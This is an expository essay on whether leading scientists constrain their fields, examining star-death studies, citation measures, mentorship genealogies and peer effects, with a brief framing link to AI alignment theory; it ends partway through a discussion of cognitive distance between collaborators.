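# Do dominant scientists constrain how their fields think? The evidence, and what it implies for AI alignment theory

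## The question and how it is studied

Whether leading scientists limit how their fields think is a question in the science of science, the quantitative study of research through records of papers, citations, grants and careers. Discussions of it usually start from a remark by the physicist Max Planck in *A Scientific Autobiography*, which appeared in English in 1950. Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already used to it, rather than because the opponents are persuaded. This claim is now called Planck's principle.

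Planck's original German is milder than the English version. According to Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, it says that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by persuasion and that its opponents die out *gradually*, so Planck was describing a tendency. In *Adage*, O'Toole (2017) traced the blunter saying that science makes progress funeral by funeral to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck.

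Planck was writing about an old quarrel over heat. As a young physicist, he had argued that the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one differs in kind from the fall of a weight, while the established view treated the two as alike. He recalled that he could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. But the story fits his principle less well than he supposed. By his own account, physicists were persuaded by an argument, though it came from Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory rather than from him. Planck had also been somewhat hostile to the atomic theory in those years, but he later changed his mind and based a famous law of radiation on it.

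A single memoir cannot show how often leaders delay new ideas, or how they do it. To find out, researchers need to study many fields, estimate how each would have developed without its leader, and define exactly what a leader might delay.

### Entry, topic and framing

A dominant scientist might constrain who enters a field, which topics its members study, or which framing they take for granted. Entry is the easiest to observe, since author lists show who publishes. A topic is what a piece of research is about, and researchers usually measure it by keywords or text similarity. A framing is the set of assumptions about what the problem is, which methods suit it and what an answer would look like. One of these can change without the others. Many new people may enter a field and all take up the old topics, and a field may move on to new topics while its members still pose problems in the same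 way.

The study of heat, for example, kept its topic while its framing changed. In the view that Planck opposed, heat passes from a cooling cup of coffee to the room much as a weight sinks from a shelf to the floor, and the important quantity is the size of the drop. Some physicists even disputed that an absolute zero of temperature exists, arguing that one can measure only differences in temperature, as with height. In the view that Rudolf Clausius introduced and Planck sharpened, nothing can completely undo the cooling. Physicists then compare the states at the beginning and the end by calculating entropy, whose total increases in every such process. The two camps disagreed about what there was to explain, but both studied the passage of heat from hot to cold, so a program that sorted their papers by keyword would probably group them together.

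Planck's early career also shows that leaders can help and hinder at once. In a prize essay at Göttingen, Planck sided with Hermann von Helmholtz of Berlin against Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's professor of physics. The faculty gave the essay second prize and awarded no first prize, which Planck attributed mainly to his remarks on Weber. The same remarks won him goodwill in Berlin, where he was soon offered a post.

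Researchers have defended four views on whether and how dominant scientists constrain their fields. The first is that leaders keep newcomers out, so a field opens up only after its leader has gone. The second is that people do more and better work with a leader than they would alone. The third is that resistance to new ideas comes with age, because scientists of any rank grow attached to the ideas they learned early. The fourth is that students may take over their adviser's topics and habits and carry them into their own careers.

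All four could be true together, but they imply different outcomes when a leader dies. If leaders keep newcomers out, more newcomers should enter the field. If leaders help their colleagues, those colleagues should publish less. If age is the obstacle, the death of a 45-year-old leader should do little to open the field. If advisers train students to think as they do, the students will continue their work and the death may change little.

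People now ask the same question about alignment theory, which covers conceptual and mathematical work on making AI systems pursue intended goals but not experiments on existing models. By some accounts, a few senior figures trained most of its theorists, so nearly everyone in the field could have inherited an assumption that those few never examined.

### Estimating what a field would have done without its leader

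Researchers can't remove the leaders from a random half of scientific fields and watch what happens, but studying leaders who die comes close to that experiment. When an active scientist dies, the cause usually has nothing to do with the state of the field, whereas a leader who retires or changes subject may be leaving because the field has gone stale. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin therefore studied the deaths of 452 stars in the life sciences, meaning scientists in the top few percent of their field by funding, citations, prizes or academy membership.

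They defined narrow subfields around each star. Each subfield consists of the papers, typically a few dozen, that a text-matching program ranks as closest in content to one of the star's own. A collaborator is a scientist who wrote a paper with the star before the death, and everyone else is a non-collaborator. Some non-collaborators had been the star's rivals in the subfield for years, whereas outsiders, who need not be young, had published little or nothing there before entering.

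Subfields grow and decline for reasons unrelated to a star's death, so counting papers before and after it is not enough to measure its effect. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-collaborators publish 10 papers a year in a subfield before its star dies and 9 a year afterwards, while in a matched subfield whose star lived, the figure falls from 10 to 8.3. If the first subfield had followed the same trend, it would also have fallen to 8.3. It fell only to 9, so the death is estimated to have raised non-collaborators' output by about 8% (9/8.3 ≈ 1.08), even though a before-and-after count alone would show a 10% fall.

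The real numbers also decline, as the invented ones do. Azoulay and colleagues report that activity in both groups peaked roughly two years before the death and then fell, more steeply in the matched subfields.

The result depends on how well the comparison subfields match those of the dead stars. For each relevant paper by a dead star, they looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author (in the life sciences, normally the head of the laboratory) was a star still living. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. They used the subfield around the second paper as the comparison and assigned it the dead star's date of death. They discarded any comparison paper close in content to the dead star's work, since the death might have affected its subfield too. The method assumes that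 without the death both groups would have continued in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can check whether they moved in parallel before the death, and they did.

With tens of thousands of subfields, of different ages and observed in different years, simple ratios no longer suffice. Azoulay and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, a common form of regression for counts such as papers per year. In simplified notation it is

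expected papers = exp(b0 + b1 × After + b2 × After × Lost + other terms)

The variable After equals 1 in the years following the death, or following the assigned date in a matched subfield, and 0 before. Lost equals 1 for subfields that lost a star and 0 for their matches. The other terms account for the subfield's age, the calendar year and any permanent characteristics of the subfield. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the exponential of each coefficient multiplies the expected count. b1 measures the change common to both groups, and b2 measures the additional change in subfields that lost a star. In the invented example, exp(b1) is 0.83 and exp(b2) is 9/8.3. Their product is 0.9, which matches the subfield that went from 10 papers to 9.

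Exponentiating such a coefficient and subtracting 1 gives the percentage change. The study's coefficient for papers by non-collaborators is 0.082, and exp(0.082) − 1 = 8.5%, which the article's text gives as 8.6%. Reading 0.082 directly as 8.2% would be nearly right, but the error is greater for larger coefficients: 0.5 means a rise of 65%, and −0.5 means a fall of 39%.

The standard error is 0.029, so about two standard errors on either side of 0.082 give a range from 0.025 to 0.139, which converts in the same way to roughly 2.5% to 15%. The data are therefore fairly clear evidence of some increase, but much less clear evidence of its size. Non-collaborators published on average about 3.3 papers a year in a subfield, so an 8.5% increase amounts to one additional paper every three or four years.

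### Measuring displacement by citations

A count of papers can reveal that people arrived, but what they did to the ideas they found there is another matter. For this many researchers use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017 and which Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied to more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. The intuition is that when a paper displaces earlier work, later authors will cite it alone, and when it extends earlier work, they will cite the two together. For any given paper,

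D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

- Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- Nj is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- Nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

D ranges from −1, where every later paper counted cites both the work and at least one of its sources, to +1, where every one cites the work but none of its sources.

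In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give an example in which two later papers cite a work alone, one cites it together with one of its references, and none cites only the references. Then D = (2 − 1)/(2 + 1 + 0) = 0.33. They point out that nobody would call this a major breakthrough, yet the score is positive, as it always is when Ni exceeds Nj. If 37 more papers cite only the references, D falls to 1/40, or 0.025, even though the work still has three citations. In practice, Nk is often so much larger than the other terms that many papers have very small and similar scores, according to *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (2019).

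A negative score does not mean that the work is poor. Wu and colleagues compare two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Most papers that cite the first, on self-organized criticality, don't cite the work it drew on. The second reported Bose–Einstein condensation, a long-predicted state of matter, in a gas of sodium atoms, and papers that cite it almost always cite the work it drew on too. It contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2001. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) gives the condensation paper a score of −0.55 and reports that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers (21%) score below zero.

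The index can detect a new framing only indirectly, because its users infer relations between ideas from relations between citations, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes. For example, a physicist in 1900 who cited Planck's papers on entropy but not Clausius's would have raised Planck's score, although much of the framing came from Clausius. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that long reference lists distort the index, but other researchers dispute this.

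### Tracing who taught whom

Citations reveal little about what students take from their advisers unless one knows who advised whom. Academic genealogies record this across generations of researchers. The largest, the Academic Family Tree, began as a record of neuroscientists. Volunteers contribute to it, and an American repository of dissertations later supplied a large share of its entries. *Multi-Disciplinal, Large Scale Mentorship Dataset and Demographics* (Miura, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) counts about 876,000 researchers and 1.8 million links between them. The records include a broad research area for everyone and a location for 98%, but a degree for only 54%.

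The people in this database are far from a representative sample of scientists. Miura and colleagues compared them with a much wider database of published authors and found too many neuroscientists and researchers at American and British institutions, and a strong bias towards productive and highly cited scientists. Most of the links concern undergraduate and graduate training, so postdoctoral supervision is thinly covered, even though there are nearly as many postdocs as graduate students in the figures Miura and colleagues cite.

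Students who leave research are even harder to follow. In their data on American medical schools, Azoulay and colleagues could identify trainees who took faculty posts but not those who left academia. If students who break with an adviser's approach are also more likely to leave, the ones who remain will resemble their advisers more closely than the original group did, and a researcher who sees only those who remain will overestimate how much advisers pass on through training.

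A genealogy also omits influence without supervision. Planck learned little from the lectures of Helmholtz and Gustav Kirchhoff in Berlin. He then took a doctorate at Munich, where, according to *A Scientific Autobiography*, none of the professors understood his dissertation. His ideas came from reading Clausius, who never answered Planck's letters. A genealogy would connect Planck to the professors and leave Clausius out.

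## The case that leading scientists keep newcomers out

A famous scientist can keep newcomers out of a subfield without doing anything to stop them. Researchers considering a move into the subfield may decide that it is a poor place to start because someone so prominent already works there. If many of them reason this way, outsiders should begin to arrive once that scientist has gone. The best evidence that they do comes from a study of star scientists' deaths by Azoulay and colleagues. To the researchers' surprise, most of the additional work after a star's death came from people who had been active outside the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals.

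### The stars

Azoulay and colleagues started from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Scientists could qualify through grants, citations, patents or academy membership, and younger ones could also qualify through early-career prizes and a few prestigious awards.

Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, meaning they had published or held grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, shortly before their deaths. The study counts their deaths as premature only in this sense. Their average age at death was 61, with a range from 34 to 91. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly, for example in accidents or from heart attacks. The cause is unknown for the remaining 8% or so. Nine in ten were men. On average, they had written 138 papers and received $16.6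 million in NIH grants over their careers.

### Building a subfield from one paper

One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on the genes that yeast switches on as it forms spores. Azoulay and colleagues identified the subfield around this paper with the "related articles" function of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The function compares the words in papers' titles and abstracts and the keywords assigned by the library's indexers. Two papers score highly if they share many terms, and rare terms count for more than common ones. The function does not use authors' names, journals or reference lists.

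PubMed listed 152 papers as related to the one on yeast. Azoulay and colleagues removed reviews, editorials, papers from after 2006 and papers in minor journals, which left 72. The second on the list, a 2002 paper about a protein that helps to control the same process, has a similarity score of 94%, and the last has a score of 62%. Herskowitz's collaborators wrote or co-wrote 8 of the 72. Herskowitz's paper is cited by 22 of the 72 and cites 8 others, so 42 have no direct citation link to it. A subfield built from citations would have left out many of those 42, and so would have missed scientists who worked on the same subject but ignored Herskowitz.

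Between 1998 and 2002 Herskowitz was the last author on 12 papers, each with its own subfield. For each subfield, Azoulay and colleagues counted the papers published each year from 1975 to 2006, excluding the star's own, since those would stop in any case. Repeating this for every star gave them 3,076 subfields. These are so narrow that two subfields of the same star have about an even chance of sharing no papers.

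The comparison subfields come from papers by living stars. The yeast paper had ten suitable candidates, all published in *Science* in 1998 with five to seven authors. One was a study of how the hepatitis C virus behaves in patients. Its last author was Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had received his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. By about the time Herskowitz died, his paper had 514 citations and Perelson's had 344, both in the top 1% for papers of their age. The subfield around the hepatitis paper was then assigned Herskowitz's date of death, and its collaborators are the people who had written papers with Perelson.

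Yeast spores and hepatitis C are unrelated by design, so that Herskowitz's death should not affect the comparison subfield. A single pair is weak evidence, so the study relies on the average over 31,142 comparison subfields, which belong to 5,809 living stars. About a quarter of the dead stars' papers had no suitable match and were dropped. The two remaining groups look alike. At the time of the death, the average subfield had 76 papers if its star had died and 77 if not, although the matching did not take subfield size into account.

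### What happened after the deaths

After a star's death, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison subfields, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. The subfield's total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a two-standard-error range from a 1% fall to a 12% rise.

The total follows the non-collaborators because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the subfield's papers before the death. The collaborators' output fell by a fifth, which removed about 2% of the subfield's papers, while the 8.6% gain among everyone else added between 7% and 8%. The number of NIH grants behind the papers also fell among collaborators, by 23%, and rose among non-collaborators, by 12%.

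Both changes grew steadily in the years after the death, and Azoulay and colleagues report that after five years the gain among non-collaborators was large enough to offset the loss among collaborators. This is what one would expect if outsiders need time to notice an opening, win a grant and do the work, whereas a burst of memorial articles would have faded quickly.

Azoulay told the American Economic Association, which published the study, that there was an "influx of intellectual energy" into subfields that had lost a star. The raw counts show no such influx. Activity fell in both groups, and the 8.6% reflects only a slower fall where the star had died. Part of the decline is an artefact of PubMed's related-papers function, which tends to pick papers from around the same date as the original. When Azoulay and colleagues applied it to 5,000 random papers, the counts rose and fell in the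 same way. This affects both groups equally, so it should not bias the comparison, but it means the raw curves cannot show whether a subfield was thriving or dying.

The gain is modest in absolute terms. The average star worked in about seven subfields, so a star's death led to roughly two more papers a year by non-collaborators across all of them.

### Where the extra papers rank

The additional papers were mostly heavily cited ones. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations against all papers from the same year, in a pool of 17 million, so that no single subfield could affect the scale. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1%. The increase was 26% for papers between the 95th and 99th percentiles and 13% for those between the 75th and 95th. There was no clear change in the bottom three quarters.

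The 38% figure is less certain than the others (the range is 17% to 62%), and it describes a rare event. When a star died, the average subfield contained 68 papers by non-collaborators, of which only 1.3 were in the top 1%. At that rate, a 38% increase means one more such paper per subfield in about 40 years, or one per star about every six years. Across several hundred stars, this is still a considerable number of influential papers, but hardly anyone working in a single subfield would have noticed the difference.

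Citations measure attention as well as quality. Researchers in two areas might cite a paper that brings a method from one into the other, and this alone could raise its rank. The result is strong evidence that the new work was widely used, but weaker evidence that it was better.

### What the additional papers were about

Outsiders settled close to the star's own work rather than at the edge of the subfield, where they would have competed least with the people already there. The number of papers closest in content to the star's rose by between 10% and 12%, depending on how closeness is measured, while the number of more distant papers hardly changed. The topic, in the sense used above, therefore stayed much the same.

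The sources were different, however. Papers that cite nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while those that cite at least one paper from it did not increase. Papers that do not cite the star increased by 16%, compared with 8% for papers that do. Papers with mostly recent references increased by 7%, while those with older references did not increase. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar pattern in the indexers' keywords. Papers combining two keywords that had only recently begun to appear together increased by 9%, while the change for older combinations was small and uncertain.

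These differences are easy to overstate. The subfields are so narrow that, in the years before a star's death, papers drew on average only about 5% of their references from their own subfield. A paper with no such references is therefore not unusual, and its authors may still know the area well. Papers citing the star's work also became more common, so that work did not fall out of use. The evidence supports a shift in where people looked for ideas, but Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the new papers overturned the old ones.

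### Outsiders or rivals

To see who wrote the additional papers, Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's earlier publications fell within the star's subfields. The share would be large for a long-standing rival and zero for a complete outsider. Papers by authors with no earlier work in those subfields rose by 12%, and papers by authors with a small share, up to about 6%, rose by 10%. Papers by authors with larger shares did not increase, and the estimate for authors with the largest shares is negative but very uncertain.

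Authors with no earlier work in the subfields wrote about half of all the papers, before and after the deaths, so a 12% increase among them accounts for most of the overall gain. The typical newcomer already had a career in another subfield. Scientists publishing their first paper contributed only about 1% of the papers, too few for a reliable estimate. Planck's principle, in which a new generation grows up used to the new idea, therefore describes these cases poorly.

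Azoulay and colleagues could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or had received NIH funding. A paper by someone with neither, such as a researcher in Germany or at a drug company, would count as the work of a non-collaborator even if that person had written ten papers with the star. This error occurs in the comparison subfields too, so it probably adds more noise than bias to the results.

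Scientists already working on a star's questions did not publish more after the star died, which makes it more likely that something about the star's presence had discouraged outsiders in particular. If outsiders had arrived only because the death freed up grants and left questions unanswered, we would expect those scientists to publish more too, since they were in the best position to take over the work. This does not prove that the star had discouraged outsiders, because funders and editors might also prefer a fresh approach once the old laboratory has closed.

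Obstruction probably wasn't what discouraged newcomers. "It's very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes," the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman said of rejected papers in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). In their last years, hardly any of the 452 stars held a post that let them block a competitor's grant or paper.

### Sudden and expected deaths

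The assumption that a star's death is unrelated to the state of the subfield is safer for sudden deaths than for expected ones. A star who has been ill for years may publish less towards the end, and may also prepare close colleagues to take over, which Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning". Some of the effect of losing the star could therefore occur before the death, in the baseline period. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis separately for the 229 stars whose deaths were expected and the 185 who died suddenly. The table gives the estimated change in papers by non-collaborators, converted to percentages from the 2018 version of the study. An asterisk marks estimates that would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no effect.

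| Papers by non-collaborators | All deaths | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6%* | +13.7%* | +2.6% |
| Bottom quarter by citations | −2.8% | +4.4% | −9.7% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% | +8.5%* | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% | +9.7%* | −3.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3%* | +16.3%* | +9.4% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1%* | +23.9%* | +27.5%* |
| Top 1% | +37.7%* | +39.5%* | +36.3%* |

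The overall increase comes mainly from the expected deaths. For sudden deaths, the estimate is 2.6%, with a range from −7% to +13%, so it is compatible with no effect and also with the 8.6% for the whole sample. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Even so, the sudden deaths come closest to a true experiment, and on their own they do not show that non-collaborators publish more after a star's death.

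The result for highly cited papers is much more secure than the headline figure of 8.6%, because it is nearly the same in both groups. After sudden deaths, non-collaborators seem to have published fewer minor papers and more important ones, so the total barely changed. This suggests that a star's death changes the mix of work that non-collaborators publish.

Azoulay and colleagues also considered reverse causation. Challengers might already have been weakening a star's control of the subfield, and the stress might have contributed to the star's death. Stress would most likely have killed through heart attacks, which caused the deaths of 14% of the stars. Excluding those stars makes the increase among non-collaborators slightly larger, at 9.7%. The parallel trends before the deaths are also evidence against a challenge already under way.

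### How the estimate changes with the method

The result holds in most of the other checks, though its size varies. The increase among non-collaborators was 12.7% when Azoulay and colleagues defined subfields much more broadly, with an average of 891 papers each. It was 11.1% when they excluded papers from *Science*, *Nature* and a third general journal, and 12.3% when they used a linear model instead of a Poisson model.

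Two checks make the size of the increase less certain. The main analysis uses about ten comparisons for each subfield. With only one, chosen at random, the increase drops to 5% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, which is a reasonable explanation for the greater uncertainty, but the estimate itself also fell. The other check combined all of a star's subfields into one and found an increase of 28%. In the published article, they describe this as quite similar to the main result, although it is more than three times as large. Both checks agree with the main analysis on the direction of the effect, but their estimates vary too much to justify quoting its size to a decimal place.

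The estimates also differ by type of star. Azoulay and colleagues estimate an increase for all four groups they examined, but for the most decorated scientists, who include the Nobel laureates, it is only about 3% and could easily be zero.

### Younger stars and older ones

The results by age do not support the idea that leaders hold a field back mainly because they have grown old, and if anything they suggest the opposite. When the star died before the age of 61, papers by non-collaborators rose by 11%. When the star was 61 or older, these papers rose by 1%, an estimate compatible with no change. The difference is again about 1.7 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

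The stars whose deaths attracted most outsiders do not seem to have been behind the times either. For the more highly cited stars, Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the star's last papers had more recent references and keywords than other people's papers in the same subfield. On all three of their measures, the increase after the death was larger where the star had been ahead. On one measure, it was 21% where the star had been ahead and 6.5% where the star had lagged. The increase was also larger in subfields where activity had already been slowing. These results fit up-to-date leaders of slowing subfields better than old professors defending outdated theories.

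This casts doubt on a conclusion that Azoulay and colleagues drew in the abstract of their 2018 version, where they wrote that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". If that were so, fields should open up most after the deaths of the stars who had held on longest. In the abstract of the published article, they dropped the claim and wrote only that the loss of a star gives a field the opportunity to develop in new directions.

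### New work or work moved from elsewhere

Azoulay and colleagues found no increase in the total output of non-collaborators after a star's death. They conclude that the additional papers in the star's subfield largely replaced papers the same people would have written in other subfields, so science as a whole changed direction without producing more.

However, the test behind this conclusion covers only authors who had already published in one of the star's subfields before the death. Azoulay and colleagues had a good reason to exclude newcomers. Newcomers are in the data only because they entered a subfield, and they may have entered only because the star died, so it is hard to construct a fair comparison group for them. But most of the additional papers came from newcomers, and their total output remains unmeasured.

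Even for the authors it covers, the test is not very sensitive. The estimated change in their total number of papers is close to zero, with a range from −11% to +13%. Work in a star's subfield may be a small part of what a scientist does, so a modest increase there could go undetected. The estimate for grants is tighter, between −6% and +2%, and makes a large overall expansion unlikely. The newcomers plausibly moved their effort from other subfields, since most had established careers and limited time, but the study does not show that they did.

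In the published article's linear model, the collaborators' losses offset only about a third of the newcomers' additional output, although the article says they largely offset it. The estimates are a loss of about 0.15 papers a year among collaborators in each subfield and a gain of about 0.41 among non-collaborators.

### Whether science gains

None of this shows that science would be better off without its stars. "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science," Graff Zivin said in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*. The study compares a subfield after a star's death with what it would have been over the same years if the star had lived. It leaves out the discoveries that created or enlarged the subfield, which the star had usually made by then. A star could therefore delay newcomers for a decade and still have done far more good than harm.

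The newcomers may also take the old leader's place and keep later newcomers out. According to Azoulay and colleagues, scientists who enter a field after a star dies are disproportionately likely to become stars. Their output will probably follow the usual pattern for stars, in which the number of papers rises to a peak and then declines, and the most highly cited work comes earlier than the rest.

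Azoulay and colleagues name two ways control over a field might be useful. In a young field, a leader who limits entry may help people build on one another's work from shared assumptions and methods. The prospect of one day directing a field may also encourage scientists to take risks early on. The researchers cannot measure either benefit with their data, so they decline to draw policy conclusions. A funder who read the study as a case for term limits or compulsory retirement would be going beyond its findings, especially since the effect came mainly from the deaths of younger stars.

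### Beyond the life sciences

All the stars worked in American life sciences, where most researchers belong to small, fairly separate subfields and work in medium-sized laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields that are organized differently. They suggest that people who control access to scarce equipment, such as a particle accelerator, may favour successors from inside, and that new leaders might take over more easily in fields where scientists mostly work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. They could test only a small part of this, using the roughly 10% of subfields that depend on large clinical trials, which need more infrastructure than ordinary laboratory work. The increase there was 9%, close to that elsewhere but much less certain.

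A brief search found no independent replication or reanalysis of the study, and no use of its design in another discipline. The closest is *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), which also compares subfields that lost a star with matched subfields that did not, and follows them as late as 2019. But it examines what happens to subfields whose ideas fail to spread, and only adjusts for the deaths. The claim that outsiders arrive when a leader dies therefore still depends on one set of deaths, in one branch of science and one country, and on one way of defining a subfield's boundaries.

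## The case that leading scientists lift the people around them

A star scientist's death may bring outsiders into a subfield, but it also harms the star's collaborators, whose output there fell by 20.7% even though they were well placed to continue the work. In the opposing view, this loss shows that leaders mostly help the people around them. A star has more ideas than one laboratory can pursue, notices the flaw in a colleague's experiment and knows who has the right strain of mice. Much of this help happens in unrecorded conversations, so colleagues may not realise how much they depend on the star until the star dies.

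If this view is right, a star's collaborators should do worse for years after the star dies, even counting only papers the star didn't coauthor. A drop only in papers written with the star would show just that the star had stopped writing.

### What collaborators lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at the age of 67 or younger. They began with 248 active stars and excluded the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had 5,267 collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools, or about 47 each. Most of these collaborators had weak ties to the star. The typical collaborator had written one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old.

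The researchers matched nearly every collaborator with a similar scientist who had worked with a living star, and compared the two groups by difference-in-differences. They counted all the papers each collaborator published per year, on any subject, and weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often the journal's average article is cited.

By this measure, collaborators' output fell by 8.2%. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by 5.3% (two-standard-error range 0.6% to 9.7%), so unfinished joint work accounts for only part of the loss. The decline became clear after three or four years, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. That timing fits collaborators gradually using up the star's last ideas or their own existing grants, but not grief, which should do most harm at first.

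### Skills, favours or ideas

If collaborators suffer simply because their team has lost someone with a rare skill, those who worked with the star most often should suffer most. The data do not clearly show this. After the death, collaborators with one or two joint papers published 5.5% less work without the star, while those with ten or more published about 6% more, though the second estimate is imprecise.

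Another possibility is that stars win favours for their collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues found no greater loss when the star had sat on an NIH review panel, or had co-authors who did, and former trainees lost no more than other collaborators. But only about five of the 112 stars had sat on such a panel in their last five years, so that comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. The researchers also concede that they cannot rule out influence over journals. Because they weight papers by journal, a sympathetic editor would raise a collaborator's score.

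The evidence for lost ideas is somewhat better. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords on each collaborator's papers with those on the star's, leaving out joint papers. The quarter of collaborators with the greatest overlap lost about 17% of their output, and the rest lost about 6.5%. The gap is just under two standard errors, so it is only suggestive. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference. Collaborators also seemed to lose more output when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded.

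These results count against the view that stars hold back everyone near them. The collaborators whose subjects were closest to the star's had the most to gain from the end of any such restraint, but they did worst.

### Helpful stars and merely productive ones

Studies usually define star scientists by their own output, which is a poor measure of how much they help others. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) measured helpfulness separately by counting how often authors thanked a scientist in the acknowledgements of 50,541 papers in *The Journal of Immunology*. He classed scientists as helpful if they had been in the top fifth for thanks in any year, and as productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and papers weighted by impact factor.

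Oettl then examined the deaths of 149 immunologists. When a scientist who was both productive and helpful died, collaborators' weighted output fell by 16% relative to the change after the death of someone who was neither. The fall was 14% for scientists who were helpful but not especially productive. There was no clear difference for those who were productive but not helpful, whom Oettl calls lone wolves, although they had written about twice as many papers as the helpful but less productive scientists.

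Collaborators' loss was largest, at about 15%, when the scientist who died had been thanked by colleagues for criticism and advice. It was about 10% when the scientist had supplied materials such as cells and antibodies, and routine technical help made no clear difference. Materials are easier to replace than a good critic, so this pattern supports the view that ideas matter most. After a helpful scientist died, the number of papers collaborators wrote fell no more than after other deaths, but the papers appeared in less prestigious journals and were cited less.

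However, when Oettl compared the 17 lone wolves only with similar scientists who had not died, the output of the lone wolves' collaborators rose by 12% after the deaths. He suggests that the collaborators had more time for their own work, which would mean that some stars hold back the people around them. But he calculated his standard errors as if each pair of scientist and collaborator were independent, even though dozens of pairs share a single death, so all his estimates are less certain than they look. He also could not always tell sudden deaths from expected ones.

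Authors may thank powerful people out of prudence. To check this, Oettl left out scientists who had been editors of the journal and, in a separate test, left out collaborators' papers published there. The estimates changed little.

### Students and colleagues in Nazi Germany

A law of April 1933 removed Jewish and politically suspect professors from German universities. By the end of 1934, about 18% of mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. The government dismissed professors regardless of the quality of their research, so the dismissals come close to an experiment on whole departments.

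Doctoral students suffered when the quality of their department's professors fell. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) measured that quality by the professors' average citations. He estimated that an increase of one standard deviation raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10.

Waldinger (2012), however, found no evidence in *Peer effects in science* that the physics, chemistry and mathematics professors who stayed produced less after losing even very good departmental colleagues. Another version of the study, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, found that professors did depend strongly on high-quality co-authors. A leader's help therefore seems to reach students and collaborators rather than colleagues who only share a department. *Superstar Extinction* likewise found that sharing an institution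 with the star made no clear difference.

### How near the collaborators were in expertise

If stars help their collaborators mainly through ideas, the loss from a star's death should depend on how much the star and the collaborator had in common. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined this in more detail than *Superstar Extinction* could. They found 102 prolific life scientists whose output had suddenly collapsed, and learned from obituaries and departmental records that 63 of them had died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. They then paired each of the 63 with their collaborators, excluding anyone who had never published without the star and so may have been a student, which left 9,263 pairs.

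Si and Wang measure "cognitive distance", or difference in expertise, by where people publish. They first count how often each journal cites every other journal. Two journals are close if they cite the same sources in similar proportions:

distance between journals a and b = 1 − Σ(c_ak × c_bk) / √(Σc_ak² × Σc_bk²)

Here c_ak is the number of times journal a cites journal k, and the sums run over all journals. Suppose journal A cites three journals 3, 4 and 0 times, and journal B cites them 0, 4 and 3 times. The products add up to 16 and the denominator is 25, so the distance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The distance between two scientists is the average journal distance over every pairing of one's papers with the other's, excluding their joint papers. A star who published only in A and a collaborator who divided their papers equally between A and B would be 0.18 apart.

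The real average is 0.62. The index measures a scientist's research area, not their opinions, so two immunologists with opposite theories count as close if they publish in the same journals.

Si and Wang expected a star to help in two ways. A star passes on know-how, which is easiest between people with similar expertise, and also supplies skills that the collaborator lacks, which matter most between people with different expertise. For a pair at distance d, they write the loss as

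loss = wS × (1 − d)^α + wC × d^β

The weights wS and wC measure how much an outcome depends on shared know-how and on complementary skills, and the exponents α and β are both greater than 1. If both exponents are 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.6 at distance 0, falls to 0.24 at distance 0.6 and rises to 0.4 at distance 1. Si and Wang predicted this U-shape for the number of papers. They expected high-quality work to depend almost entirely on shared know-how, so that wC is close to zero and the loss shrinks steadily with distance.

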